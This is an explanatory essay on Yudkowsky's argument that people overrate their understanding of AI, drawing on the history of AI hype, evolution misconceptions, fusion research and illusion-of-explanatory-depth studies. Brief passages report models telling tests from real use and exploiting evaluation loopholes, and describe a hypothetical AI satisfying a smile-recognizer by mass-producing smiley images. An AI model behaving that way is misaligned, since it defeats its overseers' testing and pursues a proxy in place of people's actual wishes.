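# Why people overestimate how well they understand artificial intelligence, and the history of overpromising in AI research

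## The claim that people conclude too early that they understand AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as translating a letter or diagnosing an illness. Since the field began in the 1950s, researchers and outsiders have made confident claims about how its machines work, what they will do and how soon better ones will come, and many of those claims were wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) opened *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, by writing that by far the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). His draft dates from August 2006, long before the chatbots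 that most people now think of as AI.

He reaches the claim within one paragraph, in four steps:

1. AI has a reputation for making huge promises and then failing to keep them.
2. Most observers conclude that AI is hard, and they are right that it is.
3. Difficulty alone does not give a field such a reputation. Building a star from hydrogen is hard too, yet astronomers have no name for promising stars and failing.
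4. Something else must therefore lie behind the promises: for some reason, people very easily come to think they know far more about AI than they do.

Yudkowsky thinks this problem occurs in other fields too but is unusually acute in AI. He quotes the biologist Jacques Monod's remark that everybody thinks he understands evolution. He does not name a cause in that paragraph, but later in the chapter he suggests that anthropomorphism (expecting human traits, motives or abilities in something that is not human) may be one contributing factor.

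The argument starts from broken promises and infers what would best explain them. It seems right that a task's unexpected difficulty explains why a promise was broken but not why anyone made it. The inference that researchers held false beliefs is less secure, because the promises could have other explanations. Researchers may promise what they privately doubt because funders want to hear it. Journalists may quote the boldest forecaster and make the whole field look equally bold. Or researchers may understand their current program well and misjudge only how long the next one will take, which is a much narrower mistake than wrongly thinking they understand AI.

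### Three kinds of understanding

The word "understand" covers at least three abilities that Yudkowsky's opening paragraph does not separate: knowing how a system works, predicting what it will do, and predicting when a capability will arrive.

A watchmaker knows how a watch works. She can open the case, point to the spring and the gears, and say how removing any of them would affect the hands.

People can predict what a system will do without understanding how it works. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a shortened version of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2012) describes riding to the airport through a city he does not know, with a friend driving. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. Similarly, a weak chess player cannot predict a stronger opponent's next move (if he could, he would be at least as strong), but he can predict who will win.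 Both predictions depend on a correct belief about the other person's goal. A passenger who is mistaken about the driver's destination will be just as confident in a wrong prediction.

Someone can understand how to build something and still misjudge when it will be finished. A builder who has put up forty houses knows why the walls stand and that the roof will keep out the rain, but he can still hand over the keys four months late.

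Evidence about one of these abilities is not evidence about the others. Meteorologists understand the atmosphere well but cannot say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month. A commuter who knows nothing about engines or railway signalling can predict that the 8.15 train will probably arrive at 8.20. So if a survey found that people could not explain how a chatbot works, it would not show whether they could predict its answers. A researcher whose forecast of human-level AI (a machine able to do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do) was wrong by thirty years may still have understood his own program completely.

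Failed promises in AI research are mostly evidence about timing, and sometimes about what a particular program could do. The danger Yudkowsky describes comes from a wrong belief about how a finished system will behave. He therefore needs a link between the two, which he supplies by analogy.

### What there is to understand in an AI program

How well anyone can understand an AI system also depends on how it was built. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most researchers worked on symbolic AI, which uses programs that manipulate symbols according to rules written by people. A medical program might contain a rule that fever with a stiff neck points to meningitis. A careful reader can follow such a program from question to answer, although several thousand rules may combine in ways the programmers did not expect.

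A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted in training, rather than on rules people have written. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how data passes through layers of simple connected units, with each weight setting the strength of one connection. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm changes the weights slightly to improve the result. In a network for images, the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, though no programmer specified either. So although the programmers know the training procedure in full detail, they may know very little about the network it produces.

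Large language models are neural networks that developers first train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train to follow instructions. The first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second, developers use several methods, including rewarding the model for answers that people prefer and penalising it for answers they do not. ChatGPT is a product that combines several such models with a chat window, web access and other software.

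Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models score over 90% on one benchmark of undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law. This score measures performance on those questions but does not show how a model reached its answers. It also overstates what the model can do if the questions were in its training data. Even when they were not, the score can mislead because systems often do worse in ordinary use than in tests, a difference Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

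Their survey, which covers evidence published before December 2025, also treats the three kinds of understanding separately, though not under those names. Researchers still poorly understand how models work internally. Developers often cannot predict how their own models will behave or which new capabilities they will acquire. The survey considers it equally plausible that progress by 2030 will stall near the level it describes or accelerate dramatically. A person could therefore be well informed about one of these questions and badly wrong about another.

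### Why a mistaken belief is dangerous

Broken promises about AI embarrass the field, but Yudkowsky speaks of danger because people act on what they believe they know. Few people, he writes, would press a button that they clearly knew would cause a global catastrophe. The worry is that someone will press it, confident that it does something else.

A friendly AI, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's sense, is one whose makers have chosen its motives so that it benefits people. He argues that not knowing how to build one is not deadly in any single case "if you know you don't know". People who are aware of their ignorance can wait or build something simpler, but those who wrongly believe that a system will behave well have no reason to hold back, so they run it.

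He draws the standard for real knowledge from engineering. The mathematician Henry Rice published a proof in 1953 that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers nevertheless make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they can understand. Similarly, a civil engineer who certifies a bridge for 30-ton vehicles doesn't need to know how much weight an arbitrary heap of girders would bear. She picks a design she can certify and adds a margin of safety. On this view, ignorance about AI in general would be harmless as long as the builders understood the particular system they switched on.

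Yudkowsky contrasts the engineer with the alchemist, who expected his reagents to turn lead into gold but could not say how much lead would make how much gold, or why the reagents would not turn gold into lead instead. His modern alchemists are the early researchers who thought a layered neural network would be "intelligent" if they trained it by backpropagation, a procedure that traces each error back through the layers to work out which weights to change. Yudkowsky is right that they had no good account of why backpropagation should produce intelligence, but their guess about what it could do was partly right. Developers now use it to train large language models, and it has achieved far more than the comparison with alchemy would suggest.

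Yudkowsky draws an analogy between earlier AI researchers, who held vague, strong and mistaken expectations about their programs' intelligence, and successors who might hold equally vague expectations about a program's friendliness. He supposes that these successors do build an intelligent program, by accumulating working algorithms without deeply understanding the whole. The psychological error would be the same in both cases, but it could be more dangerous in the second. Researchers find out that a program isn't intelligent when it does little, but they may discover that a capable program has the wrong aims only when it acts on them.

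Yudkowsky's chief example is a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into more intelligent machines as their innate values, so that they would value human happiness. Yudkowsky asked how such a recogniser would classify a tiny picture of a smiling face. If it classified the picture as a smile, a sufficiently powerful machine could satisfy its values by making astronomical numbers of such pictures. While the machine was still weak, it could obtain smiles only by doing what people wanted, so its designers would see nothing wrong.

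He tells an old story about the US Army, which he warns may be apocryphal, to show that ordinary testing may miss this sort of mistake. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly sorted another 100 photographs that they had held back. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers' photographs showed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Testing it on the held-back photographs had only made the researchers more confident in a false conclusion. Hibbard objected that the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) in general. He also pointed to a revised design from 2004, in which people's expressions of agreement would train the machine's recognition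 of happiness.

A thought experiment and a possibly invented anecdote can show how a false belief might survive until it does harm, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky calls this the greatest danger of AI in the chapter's opening paragraph without comparing it to any other, such as deliberate misuse. The argument's comforting implication, that people who admit they do not know will hold back, is also open to doubt, because they may still go ahead. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Admitting this did change what the developers did, as Yudkowsky would expect, but they still released the models, with additional safeguards. Bengio and colleagues also note that the pace of development can push companies to put speed before managing risk, and a company under that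 pressure could take a gamble even if it held no false belief.

### Colin Allen's reply

The shortened 2012 chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays about machines more intelligent than people, followed by a reply from the philosopher Colin Allen (2012). Allen focused on the chapter's advice and did not dispute that people understand AI less than they think. Yudkowsky had warned designers against choosing the wrong goal for a system and against assuming that it will work outside the conditions in which they tested it. Allen wrote that, as rules of thumb, these warnings "can hardly be faulted", but he compared them to the stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", which is true but of no practical use.

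Allen also complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004. Many authors had since written about well-behaved autonomous systems, some proposing quite specific designs, and Yudkowsky never said whether any of them were on the right track. Allen remembered hearing the tank story more than 25 years earlier. If its moral was to avoid relying on backpropagation, he wrote, that was "hardly news", which suggests that he thought no better of the method than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky also asked his readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman machine without explaining how anyone would get there. Allen thought the route mattered a good deal, since a machine that reasons from explicit rules may fail in different ways from one that learns from the bottom up, and developing AI through self-driving cars may carry different risks from developing it through military robots.

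Yudkowsky's main claim can be correct even if he offers no practical remedy, so the charge of impracticality does not refute it. Allen's description of engineering is a stronger objection. He pointed out that engineers improve past designs through repeated testing, rather than working out a design from theory and then simply building it. If AI develops this way, its builders will hold many false beliefs but lose most of them along the way, though some prototypes will fail. The danger Yudkowsky describes would then be limited to the mistakes that testing does not catch.

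Later evidence leans towards Yudkowsky's claim that people conclude too early that they understand AI. Bengio and colleagues find that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. Allen also ended close to Yudkowsky's view, writing that our understanding of how to build intelligent machines is low and that we have only the vaguest ideas about how to raise it.

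## The comparisons with evolution and with building stars

In his opening paragraph, Yudkowsky uses evolution as an example of another subject that people wrongly think they understand, and building stars as an example of a hard task that has never embarrassed anyone. The evolution comparison is relevant to whether people can be confident and wrong about a whole science, and the star comparison to whether such confidence explains AI's broken promises.

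In his draft, Yudkowsky (2006) recalls his father, a physicist, complaining that people made up their own theories of physics and asking why they never did so with chemistry. Yudkowsky comments that people do make up theories of chemistry. He does not measure how much worse the problem is in AI than in either subject.

### What Monod meant

The reference list of *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* traces the remark by Jacques Monod, a French molecular biologist and Nobel laureate, to his lecture "On the Molecular Theory of Evolution". It was one of the Herbert Spencer Lectures, which honour the Victorian philosopher who made evolution a general law of nature and society. The immunologist Peter Medawar, who reviewed the published lectures in 1975, wrote in *Peter Medawar on the pace of scientific change* that by "everybody" Monod meant philosophers, social scientists and the like. Monod added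 that very few people did understand evolution and that Spencer was not one of them.

This was an awkward thing to say at the Spencer lectures, but Monod was partly talking about his own upbringing. Spencer had been one of his father's heroes, and Medawar reports that Monod learned as a boy to see evolution as the way the whole universe changes and to regard progress as certain.

Monod had already described the mistake he had in mind in *Chance and Necessity*. Spencer, Friedrich Engels and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin all saw evolution as the unfolding of a programme built into the universe from the start. Darwin's theory contains no such programme. Individuals happen to differ, and the differences that help them survive and breed become more common. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books explains that a Frenchman in particular might complain because most French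 intellectuals had, for about a century, used the word "evolution" in a sense that owed nothing to Darwin, with Spencer and Engels as its representative thinkers.

Monod's target was therefore narrower than the quotation suggests on its own. He meant educated people who had attached a scientific word to a different theory and then built a philosophy on it, not the general public. This suits Yudkowsky's purpose well, since these people had no sense that anything was missing from their knowledge. But it is one biologist's quip about scholars in other fields, and Monod offered no figures.

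Medawar's main objection to the modern theory of evolution may help to explain the mistake. He found it very hard to think of anything the theory could not explain, and considered this a weakness. It could also mislead a reader, because someone who can produce an evolutionary story for the giraffe's neck, the peacock's tail and the human chin will rarely meet a case that shows they have misunderstood the theory.

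### What people know about natural selection, and what they think they know

Psychologists and teachers have since tested the second half of Monod's remark, that few people understand the theory. In *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, Shtulman (2006) gave 30 questions to 42 Harvard Summer School students. Most were still at high school, and they had taken 1.5 biology classes on average. He also gave the questions to three biologists to check the test. He told the students to answer as Darwin's theory would, whether or not they believed it, so that a creationist who knew the theory could score full marks.

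The test distinguished between two views of evolution. On Darwin's view, the members of a species vary and selection changes the proportions among them. On the older view, which Shtulman calls transformational, a species has an essence that changes as a whole, so each generation is slightly better adapted than its parents. One task used the peppered moth, the textbook case of a species that darkened during the nineteenth century. Participants received outlines of 25 moths in five rows and shaded each row as a sample from a successive period. Someone who holds Darwin's view would draw a few dark moths among pale ones, then more dark moths in later rows. Someone who holds the transformational view would shade every moth in a row the same grey and make each row darker than the last. Only 22% of participants drew something close to the first pattern, while 47% came close to the second and 31%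 drew patterns that did not clearly fit either.

Another question described woodpeckers with beaks an inch long, whose only food lives an inch and a half under the bark. Would a pair's offspring have longer beaks than their parents, shorter ones, or either? The answer is "either", because needing longer beaks does not cause them to appear.

Shtulman also found that students who reasoned in the transformational way were as consistent across the six topics of the test as those who understood natural selection. The exception was a group who seemed to have learned two correct phrases, "survival of the fittest" and "acquired traits are not inherited", and fitted them into the old theory. For the most part, then, these students had a different theory rather than gaps in their knowledge. Their theory was much like those of Lamarck and other biologists who thought in terms of essences, and because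 it gave them an answer to every question, they had little warning that they were wrong.

A sample of 42 summer-school students can't establish how common this is, but larger bodies of work point the same way. Gregory (2009), in *Understanding Natural Selection*, reviewed the research on teaching evolution and concluded that people generally understand natural selection very poorly, including many who have studied biology after leaving school. One of the studies he summarises bears directly on Yudkowsky's suspicion about anthropomorphism. In 1975 Ehud Jungwirth asked students in Israel to choose among ready-made descriptions of how living things adapt, some of which credited organisms or nature with human purposes. *Understanding Natural Selection* gives the shares who chose only descriptions free of such purposes:

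| Students | Chose only non-anthropomorphic descriptions |
|---|---|
| Grade 9 | 9–12% |
| Grade 11 | 12–25% |
| Third-year university students of agriculture | 33–49% |

Education helped, but at least half of third-year agricultural science students at university still accepted some description of the wrong kind, usually a less obvious one. Nehm and Reilly (2007), in *Biology Majors' Knowledge and Misconceptions of Natural Selection*, found misconceptions in biology majors' explanations and warned teachers of advanced courses to expect them.

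All this supports Monod on what people know, but it leaves open whether they *think* they understand, because a student who gives a wrong answer may know he is guessing. Shtulman's study contains only a hint that they do. In it, 76% of his students claimed to be familiar with Darwin's theory, far more than drew the moths correctly, but a person can truthfully claim to be familiar with a theory he would not try to explain. Shtulman also cites a national survey in which only 35% of Americans said the evidence supported Darwin's theory well. The others tended to say that the evidence did not support it, though they could have said that they didn't know. According to a digest in The Psychologist, those of Shtulman's students who understood natural selection were no more likely than the rest to consider it the best explanation of adaptation.

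*Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (Light, Fernbach and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies that compared how strongly people opposed the scientific consensus on an issue with how much they knew about it and how much they thought they knew. The seven main issues included evolution, vaccination and genetically modified food. In general, the strongest opponents of the consensus rated their own understanding highest and scored lowest on the tests of knowledge. This is the mismatch Monod described, but it was concentrated in one part of the population rather than equal in everybody.

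Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023) surveyed British adults about genetics for *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*. They found high confidence among both the strongest supporters of the science and its strongest opponents, but only the supporters knew enough to justify much of their confidence. This further complicates Yudkowsky's argument, which depends on enthusiasts who overestimate their understanding, since opponents of AI did not promise to build thinking machines. Spencer was such an enthusiast for evolution, but the British survey suggests that he was not typical of enthusiasts.

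Neither survey directly tests whether people feel they understand evolution better than other subjects, which is the comparison Yudkowsky most needs. The journalist Michael LePage, quoted on the website Science 2.0, writes that most of us happily admit we don't understand string theory, yet we are all convinced we understand evolution. This sounds plausible, because most people cannot read the mathematics of string theory, whereas anyone can follow a sentence about the survival of the fittest. But LePage gives no data, and people also overestimate how thoroughly they can explain the workings of ordinary household objects, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth.

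### A mistake that professional biologists made

AI researchers were experts in their own field, so a mistake that biologists made about evolution is a closer parallel than the misunderstandings of students and newspaper readers. Yudkowsky writes that early biologists tried to predict evolution by putting themselves "in evolution's shoes", and that this produced a great deal of nonsense, which the field began to clear away systematically only in the late 1960s. He cites *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, a 1966 book by the American biologist George Williams, as an example of this correction.

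Before Williams, many biologists explained animal behavior by its benefit to the group or the species. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that animals limit their breeding when food is short, so that the population does not exhaust its food and starve. A sensible person managing a colony of birds would order this. But nobody directs natural selection, and the arithmetic raises problems for the explanation.

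Suppose that 99 birds in a colony of 100 hold back and leave two surviving chicks each, while one greedy bird breeds as fast as it can and leaves three. For simplicity, suppose chicks inherit the habit from a single parent. The ratio of greedy to restrained birds then rises by half in every generation. Greedy birds make up about 37% of the colony after ten generations and about 97% after twenty. The colony may then starve, even though selection within it favoured the greedy birds in every generation.

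Williams accepted that selection between groups could happen. A colony of restrained birds might outlast a greedy one and spread into its territory. But he argued that this process is usually too slow and weak to outweigh selection among individuals, and that biologists should not appeal to the good of the group where an advantage to individuals explains the facts. He was attacking the habit of assuming that evolution would do what a reasonable manager would do. Biologists still argue about when selection between groups matters, using mathematics that specifies the conditions it would require.

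The episode supports Yudkowsky's argument better than the surveys do, because trained biologists had studied their subject for decades, held confident beliefs about it and gone wrong in a way that felt like common sense. He therefore recommends evolutionary biology, "preferably evolutionary biology with math", to anyone who wants to anthropomorphise less. His diagnosis is still a guess about what the biologists were thinking. Wynne-Edwards had field observations to explain, and he may simply have preferred a theory that seemed to fit them.

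The parallel is also incomplete because evolutionary biology has no reputation for making huge promises and failing to keep them. It made hardly any, even though its researchers misunderstood an important part of their subject and the public misunderstands most of it. False understanding can therefore be widespread without causing the embarrassment that Yudkowsky wants to explain.

### The logic of the star comparison

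Yudkowsky uses the star comparison as a counterexample to the idea that difficulty alone gives a field a bad reputation. Building a star is very difficult, but astronomy does not have a bad reputation.

His next step is much weaker. He infers that false understanding explains AI's reputation from the fact that difficulty does not. But astronomy and AI differ in many ways besides how well people understand them, and any of those differences might explain AI's reputation instead.

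The most obvious difference is that astronomers never tried to build a star. Hydrogen has to gather in a mass of about 8% of the Sun's, or some 25,000 times the Earth's, before it burns steadily as a star does. A defender of Yudkowsky could say that this proves his point, because astronomers know what a star requires and so know better than to promise one, whereas no AI researcher of the 1950s could have named the equivalent figure for a mind. This may well be part of the truth. But nobody has ever asked astronomers for a star, so they would have had no deadlines to miss even if they had understood stars badly.

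Astronomers try to explain stars. AI researchers set out both to uncover the processes behind human thought and to program computers to do things that only people could do, as the historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. Only the second aim requires them to deliver a machine. The fair counterpart to stellar astronomy might be the psychology of reasoning, which has not promised to build anything that reasons.

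Haigh's history also offers rival explanations for the promises. Early AI had little to sell, so its laboratories depended on persuading rich sponsors that a spectacular success was close. Its goals were also vague. Haigh cites the historian Jon Agar, who found that AI researchers blurred the categories of their work, which let them turn narrow achievements into vast promises. A program that proved theorems could count as progress towards thought in general, because nobody had defined such progress. The claims reached a public that already knew stories about thinking machines and mechanical servants. The makers of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* hired Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, to get the details of its murderous computer right.

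These explanations and Yudkowsky's can all be true. A researcher who repeats a hopeful forecast to sponsors every year may come to believe it, and a vague goal makes the belief easier to keep. But the explanations predict different things. If false understanding was the main cause, researchers should have made much the same forecasts in private as they made to sponsors and reporters, and planned their careers around them. If money or publicity was the main cause, the public forecasts should have been bolder than the private ones. The star comparison can't help decide between these explanations, because astronomers had neither the false belief nor the sponsor.

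### Fusion energy as a better test

A more useful comparison would be a field whose researchers understand the basic science but have failed to build what they promised on time. Fusion energy research comes close. Its researchers aim to release energy on Earth by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. By the end of the 1930s, physicists had worked out the main reactions that make stars shine. Most reactor designers plan to use a different reaction, between two heavy forms of hydrogen, because it happens far more readily, and they understand that reaction well too.

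In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that a way to release fusion energy under control would be found within two decades. Several decades after that deadline, fusion is still not a practical source of power, and a familiar joke says it will always be thirty years away.

In December 2022, scientists at the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction (about 3.15 megajoules) than their lasers had delivered to the fuel (about 2.05). But the lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the electricity supply. The international ITER project in France announced in 2024 that it would begin running on its full fuel mixture in 2039, four years later than planned. As of October 2026, no power station runs on fusion.

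So a field can get a reputation much like AI's even though its members understand the basic physics well. This counts against a strong version of Yudkowsky's argument, in which a record of broken promises is by itself a sign that people don't understand their subject.

Yudkowsky could answer that the physicists did overrate their knowledge of a different part of the problem. They knew how nuclei fuse, but much less about how to hold a gas at many millions of degrees in place for long enough, and the gas writhed and leaked in ways few of them had expected. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their machine ZETA had probably produced fusion by heating such a gas, and the laboratory's director said he was 90% certain. By May they had to withdraw the claim because the particles they had detected came from another process.

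I find this answer partly right, and it changes the claim.

The physicists were right about how fusion works, but they misjudged one unsolved problem, how to confine the gas, and so got the date wrong. If AI's early promises went wrong in the same way, they show that researchers misjudged the timing, but are only weak evidence about whether researchers misread their own programs.

Fusion also weakens a rival explanation, that AI got a bad name because its goals were vague. Fusion got a bad name too, and its goal is exact, since anyone can compare the energy that comes out with the energy that goes in. This kind of precision is why the ZETA claim lasted only four months. Fusion and early AI both depended on public money, were covered by a press eager for good news, and had a goal much further off than their champions said. Comparing only two fields cannot show which of these hurt their reputations.

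### Promises that came true late

Missing a predicted date does not always damage a reputation. Haigh observes that futuristic hype had always helped to sell computers, and that forecasts from the same era were also too optimistic about graphics, databases, scientific computation and communication through computers. Engineers eventually exceeded those forecasts, but AI researchers conspicuously failed to deliver what Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, had promised.

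Haigh makes the point in passing and lists no dated forecasts, so it is hard to say how late the other fields were. If he is right, though, neither difficulty nor hype is enough to give a field a bad name. Its promises must also go unmet long enough for people to notice.

He does cite the difficulty of the problems when he explains why AI's promises stayed broken. When AI researchers applied new mathematical methods for measuring how hard a problem is, they found that many of their central problems, including ones in planning, learning and reasoning, were NP-complete or worse. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem without the work growing explosively as the problem gets bigger. If each extra item in a plan doubles the computing time, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. When a computer draws a picture, by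 contrast, twice as many dots take roughly twice as much work, so a machine a thousand times faster can draw about a thousand times as many.

Yudkowsky's statement that the embarrassment "does not stem from the difficulty" is therefore too strong. Difficulty does not explain why researchers made the promises, but it helps explain why promises about AI remained unfulfilled while those about graphics came true. The difficulty was also easy to miss. Anyone can see that a star is large, but a program's success at planning a journey between five towns does not show that it will be useless for fifty.

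A field's reputation thus depends partly on how hard its problems turn out to be, which its researchers may not know when they make forecasts. A graphics researcher of the 1960s may have had no better grounds for optimism than Simon had. Faster chips made his forecast come true, so nobody has since had reason to ask how well he understood his subject.

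## How the feeling of understanding arises and how far it outruns knowledge

Since 2002, psychologists have had a simple way to ask people to explain, step by step, what they think they know, but it is too late to use it on the AI researchers of the 1960s.

### Rate, explain, rate again

The American psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the method in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. They used it to measure the illusion of explanatory depth, a name they coined. The procedure, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, had five steps:

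1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, saying how each step caused the next.
4. They answered a question that only someone who grasped the mechanism could get right, and then read an expert's explanation.
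5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People gave themselves lower ratings after writing the explanations than before. Nobody else had marked their work, so the lower ratings came from their own judgment. The drop therefore shows only how much they changed their minds, which may be much less than their original error. Someone who explains a zipper very badly may still lower his rating by only one point.

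Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta). *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004), a study of the illusion in children from kindergarten to fourth grade, likewise describes adults as much more accurate about those other kinds of knowledge. A general tendency to boast would not explain this difference, because it should also lead people to overrate their knowledge of procedures. On this evidence, people should overrate their understanding of how a chatbot produces an answer, but not their knowledge of how to get one to shorten a letter.

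Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the same basic result for devices in three preregistered studies (the plans were set in advance) with 607 people in total. Feeling powerful made only a small difference, though the researchers had expected it to strengthen the effect.

### Why people feel they understand

Rozenblit and Keil offered four explanations. First, people overestimate how much they remember of what they have seen. A cyclist looking at her bicycle can see how the chain connects the pedals to the back wheel and may assume she could describe the arrangement from memory.

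Second, people mistake knowing what a part is called for knowing how it works. Most complicated things have parts inside parts, and someone who can name a car's engine and gearbox may feel that they understand the car, though they couldn't say what happens inside the gearbox.

Third, an explanation has no obvious end. Someone who names the capital of Peru knows she has finished, but an account of how a refrigerator works could stop at the pump, the behaviour of gases or the molecules. Fourth, people recall facts and follow procedures every day but seldom have to explain a complicated system aloud, so they rarely discover that they can't.

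People may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" He wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. English speakers use the same words for both questions, so a person who can operate a device may sincerely report that she knows how it works.

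Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, list other possible causes of the illusion. People overrate their knowledge more when that knowledge is socially desirable, so they exaggerate more about inflation than about the stock market. Thinking about an object in abstract terms may hide gaps in what they know about it, and they may mistake having a phone that can find the answer for knowing it. These causes could all operate at once, and Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not settled how the illusion works.

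### When explaining a zipper shakes confidence about snow

On the usual account, trying to explain how a zipper works shows a person the gaps in her knowledge of zippers, so it should not change how well she thinks she understands snow. Meyers and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 831 people recruited online in the United States and Canada.

In the first experiment, people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them and then rated all six again. The second added a comparison group that copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The researchers also told everyone at the start that "understanding" meant being able to give a continuous chain of causes from start to finish, in case people had lowered their ratings only because they had learned what the researchers meant by it. The third experiment mixed devices with natural events,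 such as snow and earthquakes, and economic questions, such as how trade with China affects Americans.

Average ratings started near the middle of the seven-point scale, between about 3.5 and 4.1. They then fell by the following amounts:

| Experiment | The item people explained | Items they did not explain | People who copied a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| Second | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
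| Third | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Trying to explain one thing lowered people's confidence that they understood others, even unrelated ones. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining a different item lowers confidence more than explaining the item itself, because the pattern varied from item to item. In the third experiment, people who explained a speedometer felt they understood speedometers slightly better and everything else on the list less well.

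The last column complicates earlier research because people who explained nothing also lowered their ratings, perhaps because being asked the same question twice made them think they had exaggerated the first time. When their drop is subtracted, the illusion remains, but one attempt at an explanation lowers people's ratings by only 0.06 to 0.27 points. Meyers and colleagues accept that repeated questioning might account for some of the effects that other researchers have published.

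The results also leave open two explanations of the illusion. People may hold a separate illusion about each subject, and failing to explain one may make them doubt the rest. Or they may be overconfident in general, in which case the illusion would have little to do with mechanisms. In an unpublished 2015 study by Scott Roeder and Leif Nelson, even explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings of their other knowledge, which lends some support to the second explanation. If that explanation is right, there is less reason to accept Yudkowsky's claim that false understanding is unusually acute in AI.

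His argument also requires that the feeling of understanding affect what people do, and the evidence for this is mixed. In an earlier experiment from Meyers's laboratory, people who had just failed to explain something changed their opinions on economic questions more after hearing a consensus from economists than after hearing the same consensus from the public. But Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, failed three times to reproduce a well-known finding that trying to explain policies makes political views less extreme. Their participants reported understanding the policies less after trying to explain them, but kept their positions.

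### Trying to explain a chatbot

Suppose a woman who uses a chatbot most days rates her understanding of how it works at 5 out of 7. A friend then asks her to explain what happens between her sending the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Canberra" appearing on the screen.

She writes that the chatbot is a large language model, which learned from an enormous amount of text and predicts the next word. This is correct but leaves out what the program does with her question. It splits the text into words or parts of words and replaces each piece with a long list of numbers. Many layers then combine these numbers using weights set in training, so that the numbers for "capital" reflect the fact that "Australia" follows. The last layer gives a score to every piece of text that could come next. The software picks one of the high-scoring pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation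 for the next piece.

If she manages all this, her friend might then ask why "Canberra" scored higher than "Sydney", a larger city that people write about far more often. She could answer that the model learned it in training, but she would only be saying when the model acquired the ability. To give a causal explanation, she would have to say which of the model's billions of weights favour Canberra and how they work together to do it. At the equivalent point in their study, Rozenblit and Keil gave participants an expert's explanation. No complete explanation of this kind exists for a large chatbot, since even the people who build such models can explain their workings only in part.

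Some of the causes above fit her case better than others. She can't be misremembering moving parts, because she has only seen words appear in a window. But "trained", "neural network" and "predicts the next word" are labels, and each can feel like a complete explanation. She also learned to use the program well in about a minute, and may have had that skill in mind when she gave herself a 5.

If she is like the participants who explained zippers, she will lower her rating by less than a point. Her new rating would probably still be too high, because a 4 on the scale Meyers and colleagues used is the midpoint between very little understanding and a very thorough one.

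### People who saw the reasons for a model's decisions

One way to help people understand AI is to have the software explain itself. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* whether such explanations give people real understanding or only the feeling of it.

Their participants played private lenders reviewing loan requests. A model predicted how likely each borrower was to miss a payment, using seven pieces of information, such as the borrower's credit history and number of dependents. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees, each a sequence of simple questions about the borrower. Anyone can follow a single tree, but following the combined vote of 100 is impractical.

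A second program explained each prediction using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it, with the facts about the borrower as the players. The estimate for every borrower starts at 32%, the share of loan requests in the data that ended in default, and each fact moves it up or down until it reaches the model's prediction. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points.

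This explains one prediction at a time. The same fact may have a different effect for another borrower, because its influence depends on the other facts about that borrower. Someone who has studied several borrowers may therefore infer a rule that the model does not follow.

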